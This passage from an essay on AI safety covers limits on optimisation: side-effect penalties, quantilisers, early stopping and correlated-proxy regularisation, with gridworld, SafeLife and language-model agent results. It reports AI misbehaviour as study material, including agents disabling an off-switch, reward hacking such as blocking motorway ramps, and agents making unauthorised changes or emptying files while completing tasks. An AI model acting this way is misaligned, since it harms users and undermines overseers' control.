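| Position of the box | Squares the box can still reach | Simple measure | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the room | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a wall | 3 | 1 | 6/9 = 0.67 |
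| Corner | 1 | 1 | 8/9 = 0.89 |

In a similar gridworld, the quickest route to the goal involves pushing a box into a corner. An agent with no penalty scored 0, and so did agents with the simple measure, whichever baseline they used. Agents with relative reachability took a slightly longer route that left the box movable, and scored close to 1.

The relative reachability penalty still does not grow in proportion to the damage. Ten vases that can each be whole or broken have 1,024 possible combinations. Breaking the first vase puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that works down a list of shortcuts, each of which breaks a different vase, would receive a smaller penalty each time for the same harm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, and suitable weights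 could make the penalty the same for every vase.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method that Turner and colleagues propose, uses goals in place of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals that it never has to pursue. For each action, the agent estimates how well it could do on every extra goal afterwards, and how well it could do if it did nothing instead. The measured change is:

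sum of the differences, ignoring their signs / total attainable after doing nothing

In the room with the box, the extra goals could be to have the box in the middle of the room, in the middle of the top wall, or in the top right corner. Each goal is worth 1 if it is still possible, so doing nothing keeps the total at 3. Pushing the box up rules out only the middle of the room, a measured change of 1/3. Pushing it right also rules out the middle of the top wall, which raises the change to 2/3. Pushing it down or left rules out all three goals, a change of 1. Relative reachability gives all four pushes a value of 0.67.

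The extra goals need not resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues chose theirs at random, usually 30, and found that five were enough. They think this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with making many kinds of product.

The penalty ignores signs, so it also applies when an agent becomes able to achieve more. Turner and colleagues want this because an agent that people are about to switch off can achieve more if it disables the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage that.

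They tested the method in five small gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid:

| Side effect | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Attainable utility, baseline of no action since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
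| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its small world, but a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch. Relative reachability was also at a disadvantage, because it used the baseline that causes offsetting and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass every test with their baseline and their way of counting. The table is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for using goals instead of states.

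### How large to make the penalty

Suppose a household robot can do any of five things, with these invented gains and measured changes:

| Option | Gain | Measured change | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 2 | λ at which the score is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mop the floor | 20 | 2 | 19 | 16 | 10 |
| Empty the bins | 8 | 1 | 7.5 | 6 | 8 |
| Move the furniture and dust behind it | 6 | 4 | 4 | −2 | 1.5 |
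| Straighten the books | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Take the shortcut through the vase | 1 | 10 | −4 | −19 | 0.1 |

With no penalty, the robot does all five. As λ rises, it first gives up the shortcut and then the furniture. It drops an option when λ exceeds the option's gain divided by its measured change, so it first drops those with low gain relative to their measured change. Straightening the books gains as little as the shortcut but is still worth doing at λ = 2. The hurdle for the booking site would have treated these two options alike, because it depended only on the gain. If every option changed the surroundings equally, the penalty and the hurdle would be the same rule.

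Often the agent has to choose a single plan. In *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, TurnTrout (2020; Turner's forum name) gives an example with working hours in place of impact. Mowing a lawn takes one hour and pays $20, while delivering newspapers takes four hours and pays $45. The newspapers pay $11.25 an hour, so they may look worthwhile to someone who values an hour at $10. But compared with mowing, they add $25 for three more hours, or $8.33 an hour, so that person should mow the lawn. TurnTrout proves that this holds generally. If an agent already has the plan with the most gain per unit of impact, switching to a larger plan adds less gain per unit of added impact than the larger plan's overall ratio of gain to impact.

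A designer can therefore start with a high λ, at which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does something useful. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent with λ above 1 never went to the goal, because reaching it ended the episode, after which the agent could no longer pursue any extra goal. The danger is lowering λ too far, since an agent with too small a λ pushed the crate into the corner.

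TurnTrout gives a condition under which some values of λ, the weight on the impact penalty, allow reasonable plans but not catastrophic ones. Suppose gains are rated from 0 to 1, reasonable plans have gains between 0.4 and 0.7 and an impact of at most 1, and catastrophic plans have an impact of at least 10. Once λ is below 0.3, the best reasonable plan beats any plan with a gain under 0.4, because it gains over 0.3 more and its penalty is less than 0.3. A catastrophic plan can gain at most 1, so it can't beat doing nothing until λ falls below 0.1. The designer can therefore lower λ by a factor of three after reasonable plans become available. The factor rises to 4.5 if the catastrophic plan has to beat the worst reasonable plan instead of doing nothing.

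Lindner and colleagues warn that a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps could go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Halving λ each time would avoid this if the safe range spans a factor of three. That condition requires a limit on gains and a measure that gives every catastrophe at least ten times the impact of a reasonable plan. A commenter on TurnTrout's post imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a gain of 10^1000, which no ordinary λ would rule out. TurnTrout replied that gains in the model can't exceed 1.

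In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ while a language-model agent works, raising it after a harmful action and lowering it after a safe one. In a text adventure game with a target violation rate of 10%, the actual rate was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without a penalty, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. The method depends on someone noticing the harm, so it can't correct for effects that stay hidden.

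### Damage and reward in SafeLife

Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2020, when researchers tested side-effect penalties mainly in tiny grids. SafeLife, which Wainwright and Eckersley released in 2019, was a harder test. Its boards follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which a cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (2021), Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used SafeLife to test whether agents without a side-effect penalty do more or less damage as they receive more training.

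The agent had to build patterns of living cells on marked squares and then go to an exit. Green patterns on the board did not affect the reward but could get in the way. Burden and colleagues ran each board for 1,000 more steps after the agent finished, and compared where green cells tended to be with where they would have been without the agent. The damage score ranges from 0, if the agent did not disturb the green cells, to 1, if it destroyed them all. The researchers trained two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, for 5, 10 and 30 million steps, and tested each version on 13,000 boards of varying difficulty.

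| Agent | Training steps | Boards passed | Average reward (1 = maximum) | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | None | 9.7% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.70 | 0.24 |

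Reward and damage did not rise or fall together. DQN's reward nearly doubled with more training while its damage hardly changed, and PPO's damage fell by a quarter with little change in reward. Unlike the content feed, SafeLife has no single shared budget, so an agent can often finish its task without disturbing the green cells.

The DQN with the least training did the least damage of any agent, but it explored only 7% of the board and passed fewer boards than random moves did. Its average damage divided by its pass rate is 5.3, compared with 0.34 for the best PPO agent, so passing a given number of boards would cause much less damage with the PPO agent.

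The results for individual boards show a clearer pattern. PPO did little damage where it earned almost no reward, the most where its reward was about 0.4, and very little where it earned the maximum. Burden and colleagues suggest that in the middle cases the agent only partly knows what to do. Differences between boards may also explain the pattern, since some were small, had few green cells and were easy to solve. The averages in the table show no such peak for PPO, so the pattern does not establish that an agent becomes more dangerous halfway through its training.

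### Language-model agents

Language-model agents now handle email and write software with access to real files. Recent tests check what else these agents change while completing a task. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covers 11 models and 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the request authorised, and a program flagged any others. In one task, a user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent may also comment on a linked internal ticket.

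The agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs. They made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the successful ones. Many of these cases came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward Alice's email when two of her emails fit the description. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Not all of these changes do harm, and the overall rate falls to 7.6% when counting only changes visible outside the organisation.

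Success rate was a poor predictor of side effects here too. MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both achieved the goal in 85.6% of runs, but MiniMax made unauthorised changes in 18.4% of runs and Gemini in 5.5%. Using a list of authorised changes avoids the need for a general measure of change, but someone has to write a list for every task.

In *VeriHarm-Bench*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) searched for cases in which success hides harm. They had a language model slightly alter the instructions for programming tasks until an agent completed the task while also doing harm that nobody had requested. One task is to append a second file to a first, using a script that people can run repeatedly without adding the same text again. The agent avoids the repetition by emptying the second file.

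The search produced 1,046 cases. Chen and colleagues gave the 150 with the highest quality scores to four stronger models, which on average completed 95.1% of the tasks, but only 37.0% without causing the harm. The best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 44.7% without it. The researchers chose tasks that had already led an agent to do harm, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Human reviewers also judged 4 of a sample of 25 tasks to be invalid. Even so, the stronger models repeated more than half of the weaker models' original mistakes.

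Other AI systems are not yet good at identifying these side effects. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), AI judges reviewed the work of agents that operate computers. The best judge for side effects correctly labelled 24.1% of them, compared with 77.7% of critical mistakes. It may have noticed some of the rest but put them in the wrong category.

### What the measure misses and what it blocks

The main objection to side-effect penalties is that they protect only what the measure of change covers. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of its waste. Suppose one process releases a tonne of poison and another, equally productive, releases three tonnes of oxygen. The system will choose the poison at any penalty weight λ above zero. Raising λ increases the poison's advantage, and a high enough λ makes the system shut the plant down. Quantilisers,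 which pick at random from the top-scoring options, avoid this particular error because they need no measure of change.

A more detailed measure can instead penalise harmless actions. In a chaotic system such as the weather, any movement eventually changes almost everything, so an agent that could predict all the consequences would receive a large penalty whatever it did. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, since a harmless movement should barely affect those probabilities.

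Stuart Armstrong commented on Vika's post that a measure of side effects has to distinguish the death of a pedestrian from a pigeon flying off the road. Vika replied that a death removes far more options, so a measure based on options would penalise it more. This reply is less convincing when an agent must run over one person, several pigeons or several cats, a case another commenter raised. Turner agreed that such choices require information about human values, and that breaking a vase on the other side of the planet would not affect an agent's own options. But he cares more about preventing a very capable AI from gaining power, and thinks a penalty could do this without information about human values. Vika suggested that agents might learn some of that information from how people have arranged the world.

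Penalties can also block useful changes. If the chemical plant's system found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, a penalty would discourage the system from using it. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, argue that drastic action may sometimes be necessary, such as to protect people from a hostile AI. They also note that an agent has to learn about its surroundings before it can calculate these penalties, so the protection is least reliable when the agent first enters the real world.

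A designer can allow for a large change that people want by rewarding it, as with the omelette, but only if somebody has thought of it. For changes nobody has anticipated, Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask a person. *Task Success Is Not Enough* reports that telling three models to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points.

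## Rules for stopping early or choosing less greedily

A side-effect penalty needs a measure of what an agent changes. Other rules limit hidden harm without that measure, by having the chooser stop sooner, follow the metric less strictly, stay close to familiar behaviour or consider fewer options. Each rule's guarantee depends on an assumption, and each rule gives up some gain on the metric.

### Stopping before true value can fall

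*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why the true reward often rises and then falls as an agent learns to maximise a proxy. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, so every possible behaviour is a point in a space. The environment limits which frequencies are possible, and these limits form the flat walls of the space. Total reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the proxy and the true reward each rise fastest in one fixed direction.

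In two dimensions, this is like walking across a field with straight walls and no inward corners. Suppose the proxy is the distance walked east, and the true value is the distance walked 30° north of east. The walker starts in the middle and heads east until a wall blocks the way. Following the wall is then the quickest way to get further east.

| Part of the walk | Proxy gained per metre | True value gained per metre |
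|---|---|---|
| Open field, due east | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Along a wall running 50° south of east | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| Along a wall running 70° south of east | 0.34 | −0.17 |

Each new wall turns the walker further from east, so the proxy gains shrink, just as they do further down the booking firm's list. True value rises at first, then falls along the last wall.

Now suppose the walker knows only that the true direction is within some angle θ of east. Along a wall that runs at an angle φ from east, true value might fall if φ + θ is more than 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. Since cos φ is the proxy gained per metre, the walker can apply this test without knowing the true direction. The rule is to stop when

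proxy gained per unit of distance / the steepest possible gain < sin θ

With θ at 30°, the threshold is 0.5, so the walker follows the first wall and stops at the second. The threshold is a hurdle like the booking firm's, but it applies to the gain per unit of change in behaviour instead of per option.

If the true direction is within θ, true value never falls before the walker stops. If the proxy gains also shrink steadily, no other stopping point on the route has a better worst case. But if the true direction is further away than θ, the rule may not help. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned proxy, or by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour. Overestimating θ is safe but makes the agent stop earlier.

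The rule can stop the walker too early because it guards against the worst possible direction. If the true direction had been 30° south of east, the last wall would have added 0.77 per metre, and the walker would have missed that gain by stopping.

The experiments used small artificial environments, including grids, cliffs, branching trees and worlds with random rules. Karwowski and colleagues drew pairs of random rewards, used one as the true reward and blended it with the other in varying proportions to make proxies. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward from using it was 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

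Only 19.3% of the runs had a fall to prevent, so the rule makes most sense where a fall would be very serious, as Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge. That figure is not an estimate for real systems, whose rewards are not random and whose environments are much larger.

### Stopping when things seem to get worse

Neth suggests a rule called "chill optimization", which needs no angle. The chooser maximises the best proxy available and stops if things are getting worse overall, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. This is less demanding than changing the proxy according to the sensitivity of each attribute, because the chooser needs to know only the direction of change. But its guarantees are weaker, since it may never reach the best state and can leave people worse off than at the start if true value falls immediately.

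Noticing a gradual decline a little late matters little, because options just past the break-even point do little net harm. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which true reward collapsed abruptly while the proxy kept rising. A chooser would easily notice such a collapse, but only after it had happened.

The rule also assumes that people can tell whether true value is rising or falling, which is hard if true value depends on things they can't measure. Neth adds that a policy's effects may be delayed or obscured by other causes. A policy could be helping while a natural disaster makes conditions worse, and stopping it would then be a mistake. Continuing a bad policy seems at least as likely an error, since a growing economy can hide the damage. Even when people notice that true value is falling, a law or an institution may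 require them to continue, and an AI system may resist being switched off. Neth thinks it is still easier to make AI systems accept being switched off than to design an ideal proxy for every situation.

Some theory supports holding back even with a poor proxy. Marklund and colleagues, who showed that a very capable agent with a fixed goal tends towards catastrophe, also proved what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information designers give about what they want, there is some proxy with which a sufficiently constrained agent improves on the status quo. The proof doesn't show which proxy to use or how much to constrain the agent, so somebody still has to find out when to stop.

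### Picking at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers as a safer alternative to taking the top option. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, which might give each option the probability that a person would choose it. It ranks the options by the metric and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes greedy.

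Suppose each option has a base probability p and a hidden cost c that is never negative. Inside the top fraction, the quantiliser divides each probability by q so that they add up to 1. Outside it, the probability becomes zero. No option therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, which limits the expected hidden cost:

sum of (new probability × c) ≤ sum of (p/q × c) = (1/q) × average hidden cost under the base distribution

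Ten equally likely options with a total hidden harm of 50 have an average harm of 5. If all the harm is in the top three options, a random choice from the top 30% has an expected harm of 50/3, or about 16.7. This equals the bound of 5/0.3, so nobody can lower the bound without knowing more about where the harm is.

| Where the hidden cost of 50 lies | Random choice from all ten | Random choice from the top three | Top option |
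|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all ten | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evenly over the top three | 5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| All in the top option | 5 | 16.7 | 50 |
| All in the bottom seven | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A greedy chooser could incur the full 50, while the quantiliser's expected cost never exceeds 16.7. However, the quantiliser gains less on the metric. In the next table, the gains are the booking firm's, and the staff know only that the hidden cost averages 5 and is never negative.

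| Random choice from | Average gain | Highest possible expected cost | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% (the top option) | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Top 20% | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| Top 30% | 65 | 16.7 | 48.3 |
| Top 50% | 45.4 | 10 | 35.4 |
| The whole list | 24.15 | 5 | 19.15 |

The best guarantee comes from tossing a coin to choose between the top two changes, which yields 20 fewer bookings than choosing the top one. In the original example, where every change had a hidden harm of exactly 5, the coin toss would have had no benefit.

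Best-of-n has a similar bound, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Best-of-16 and a quantiliser with q at 1/16 both multiply the expected hidden harm by at most 16. But the quantiliser's average answer ranks higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.94 for best-of-16, on a scale from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Taylor proved more generally that no rule has a better worst case than a quantiliser under the same limit on how much likelier an option can become.

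Someone who works through the whole list needs a rule for when to stop, because quantilisers do little to help them. Drawing at random from the top only changes the order in which they take the options, and the side effects of all ten add up to 50 in any order.

A series of separate choices can weaken the bound too. If an agent makes ten choices in a row and picks from the better half each time, a particular sequence can become 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as under the base distribution. If that sequence causes the harm, limiting each choice to a factor of two offers little protection. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent could instead apply the rule once to whole plans, which restores the factor of two but requires a base distribution of whole plans.

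### What a quantiliser needs from its base distribution

This protection depends entirely on the assumption that a choice from the base distribution is acceptably safe on average. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that could reduce cancer rates by making another fatal disease more common. A quantiliser is unlikely to choose this plan if it is very rare in the base distribution, but quantilising offers no protection if the plan is common there.

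*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, compares quantilising to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It warns that lowering q seems to improve performance while raising the risk, until the method fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely options is disastrous and has the highest score. The chance of picking it is 1% when choosing at random from the top tenth, 10% from the top hundredth and 100% from the top thousandth. Someone who lowers q after every successful trial could easily reach the top hundredth without seeing a disaster.

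Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examines cases where hidden effects can also be good. A good average can then conceal serious harm among the top-ranked options. In the example with ten options, suppose the average hidden harm is still 5 but each of the bottom seven options does hidden good worth 5. The hidden harm of the top three must then average 28.3, well above the bound of 16.7.

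If hidden good has a known upper limit, the quantiliser still has a weaker guarantee that accounts for that limit. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, Carey shows that only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If hidden harm is limited but hidden good is not, no quantiliser between imitation and greedy choice has a better worst case than both.

He also tested quantilisers in three video games, using recorded human play as the base distribution. In each game he compared them with an agent trained to maximise a flawed score and with an agent that imitated all the recorded play:

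- In Mountain Car, the flawed score rewarded being far to the right, so the trained agent stayed on a hill and never went to the finish.
- In Hopper, it rewarded leaning forward, and the trained agent fell over.
- In Video Pinball, it was the ordinary game score, which the trained agent raised by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

The quantilisers had higher true reward than the trained agent in all three games. In Hopper, a quantiliser that learned from the top 1% of games also did substantially better than plain imitation, but in the other two games the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two, Pinball, was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help. One reason may be that the quantilisers only approximated the selected play and had less play to learn from than the imitator did.

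### Staying near known behaviour

A designer may trust a proxy for familiar behaviour even if they can't trust it everywhere. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. The familiar behaviour is called the *base policy*, and could be the way people normally drive. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r > 0 with true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when an agent that optimises such a proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy.

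One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journey times because the two are correlated in normal traffic. But the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, which sped up traffic already on the motorway and left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation in normal traffic gave no information about its effects.

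Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward can change when the agent departs from the base policy:

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both improvements are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. It is the average, over what the agent now does, of the new frequency divided by the old frequency, minus 1. The guarantee requires that the agent do only things the base policy sometimes does.

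The square root in the formula accounts for the part of the proxy that is unrelated to true reward. That part has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and a change in behaviour of size χ² can raise the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. In the worst case, the agent's whole change in behaviour raises only the unrelated part.

Choosing at random from the top fraction q gives a χ² of 1/q − 1. Suppose a chatbot's scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9 with true value. The guarantee then depends on how strictly the developer selects:

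| Random choice from | χ² | Proxy improvement | Guaranteed true improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Top 20% | 4 | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| Top 5% | 19 | 2.06 | 0.18 |
| Top 1% | 99 | 2.67 | −1.86 |

Selecting less than about the top fifth of options weakens the guarantee, and at the top 1% the guarantee no longer rules out harm. If the correlation were 0.8, the guarantee for the top fifth would fall from 0.59 to 0.25. These guarantees are for the worst case, so the actual result could be much better.

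In training, the method subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy. One difference from the usual penalty on the KL divergence of a chatbot's answers is that χ² grows much faster when the agent does something very rare. In the earlier example of a model that gives one-in-a-billion answers 1% of the time, the KL divergence was only 0.15 nats, but the χ² is about 100,000.

The other difference is that the penalty covers the situations an agent reaches as well as its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than normal each time changes its actions only a little, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that answers single questions, measuring actions alone gives the same result as measuring both.

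Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The pandemic proxy omitted the political cost of lockdowns, and the diabetes proxy prioritized saving money on insulin. In the tomato world, a robot got extra reward for standing in a sprinkler, which made every plant look watered. For the chatbot, true reward was the score from a larger reward model, as in the gold-model experiments. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

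| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
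| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent always did worse than the base policy without a penalty and always did better with the χ² penalty. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, the penalized agent achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it achieved only 11%. A good pandemic policy may have been too different from the base policy for the agent to find while staying close to it.

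These figures somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because each comes from the penalty size that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure true reward couldn't identify that size. The theory suggests a size, but calculating it requires r. People could estimate r by judging a sample of ordinary behaviour, which is easier than judging whatever an optimised agent might do.

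In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. This tightens the lower limit and raises the guarantee for the top fifth in the chatbot example from 0.59 to 0.64. Their agents also had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in five test environments.

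### Restricting the list

A stricter aim is to use a proxy that Skalse and colleagues call *unhackable*, meaning that switching to an option with a higher proxy value never lowers the true value. An unhackable proxy can still give the same value to options that differ in true value.

Suppose a robot can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because a plan with a higher count is never worse for the owner than one with a lower count. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of a proxy if together they matter no more than any single thing that remains.

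Even the two-room proxy fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can use any policy, including random ones, an unhackable proxy either ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

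The main idea of the proof is to compare each policy with a weighted coin toss between two others. If proxy and true reward never conflict, they share a best policy and a worst one. Choosing between these two by coin toss can give any average reward in between, depending on the coin's weight. Any other policy therefore matches one such coin toss in true reward and one in proxy reward. If the two coins had different weights, a coin weighted between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which would be a conflict. The two weights must therefore be equal for each policy, so both rewards rank all policies the same way. A longer argument covers agents that can't commit to a single coin toss at the start.

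This result holds even if we consider only policies with high proxy scores, because the agent can still make small random adjustments to them. A finite list of options avoids the result because the true reward can change gradually until the first pair of options is about to swap places. At that point the pair is tied and no pair has reversed, so the changed reward is an unhackable proxy that differs from the original.

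This argument needs a condition that the original theorem omitted. With only two options, the first tie makes the proxy useless. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by requiring that the points representing the options' behaviour not all lie on one line.

Whether a proxy is hackable also depends on what counts as an option. If the booking firm can make only one change, the number of bookings is an unhackable proxy, because every change does the same hidden harm and so the harm doesn't affect their order. The proxy becomes hackable if the firm can make any collection of changes, because all ten together bring more bookings than the first six but have a lower true value.

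A finite list also lets people check the options themselves. Ten changes make 45 pairs to compare, but the 1,024 possible collections of those changes make more than half a million pairs. The theorem shows that an unhackable proxy exists but doesn't help anyone find it without knowing true value. In practice, a short list helps mostly because people can inspect it, and its drawback is losing whatever the excluded options would have brought.

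Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if misleading comparisons exist, whether or not an agent will find them. For example, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but a robot is very unlikely to come across that policy while learning the task.

### Rivals who do not hold back

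A common objection to all these rules is that a chooser who holds back will lose to rivals who don't. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), an overview of safety methods for advanced AI, raises a related concern about the performance of *satisficers*, which take the first option above some threshold, and quantilisers. Both restrict an AI system's planning everywhere, even where the proxy is fine, and according to the overview they are probably not worth the lost performance.

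How much a chooser loses depends on the rule. If the booking firm stops at the break-even point, a rival that makes all ten changes gets only 3% more bookings. The rules in this section can lead to much larger losses, because they guard against harm when nobody knows where it occurs. A firm would find it hard to give up 10% to 44% of its reward, as in the early-stopping experiments, if its competitors didn't give up any of theirs.

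It also matters who suffers the hidden harm. If clutter drives the rival's customers away, the rival's lead will not last. OpenAI had to withdraw its flattering update within days, partly because its own users complained. But when the harm falls on outsiders, as when fuel crops cause distant forests to be cleared, the rival keeps the whole gain. A firm that holds back alone may then lose business to one that does the harm anyway. A rule that binds every competitor would remove this disadvantage, if someone can enforce it.

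Competition can also reward gambling. Suppose ten firms each choose an option with a 10% chance of ruin, and an eleventh chooses a safe option with a smaller gain. On average, nine of the ten survive, and all nine are ahead of the careful firm. Anyone who looks only at the survivors will conclude that caution was a mistake. The objection is therefore a good prediction of what will happen without common rules, but it doesn't show that the gamble was worth taking.

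### Working on the aim before optimising for it

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has written about the dangers of optimising too hard, recommends spending more effort on clarifying the aim. He imagines an assistant whose employer wants to get to a meeting in a nearby city as fast as possible. The assistant first thinks of a taxi or a train, then of a helicopter and a driver who breaks the speed limit, and finally of a private jet and a parachute. The plans get faster, but the employer also cares about money, the law and safety. A short conversation about the aim would have ruled out most of them.

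The assistant's first ideas were good partly because they were ordinary. People often take taxis and trains because these usually work well, and a long search discards that information. A quantiliser keeps it through the base distribution. Cotton-Barratt suggests simpler ways of keeping it, such as taking the first fairly good option, or finding several and choosing the one that feels best.

He thinks it is often worth spending 3% to 30% of the time for a task thinking about its purpose. As a rough illustration, suppose each doubling of that thinking time makes the rest of the work 10% more effective. If t is the share of time spent this way, the result is proportional to t^0.14 × (1 − t), which is highest when t is about 12%. Under this assumption, the exact share matters little, because any share from 3% to 30% gives a result within 10% of the best. A task with an obvious aim, such as winning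 a chess final, needs much less thought about its purpose.

Cotton-Barratt does not recommend mild optimisation everywhere, because some options are hundreds of times better than others, and a chooser who settles for the first acceptable one may miss most of the possible good. He also sees no harm in searching intensively just to generate ideas, as long as nobody has to adopt the winner if it looks foolish. The booking firm could rank its ten changes by bookings, then ask the support team about each one before making it. Its staff might well learn about the clutter that way, but probably not about a harm that customers never mention.
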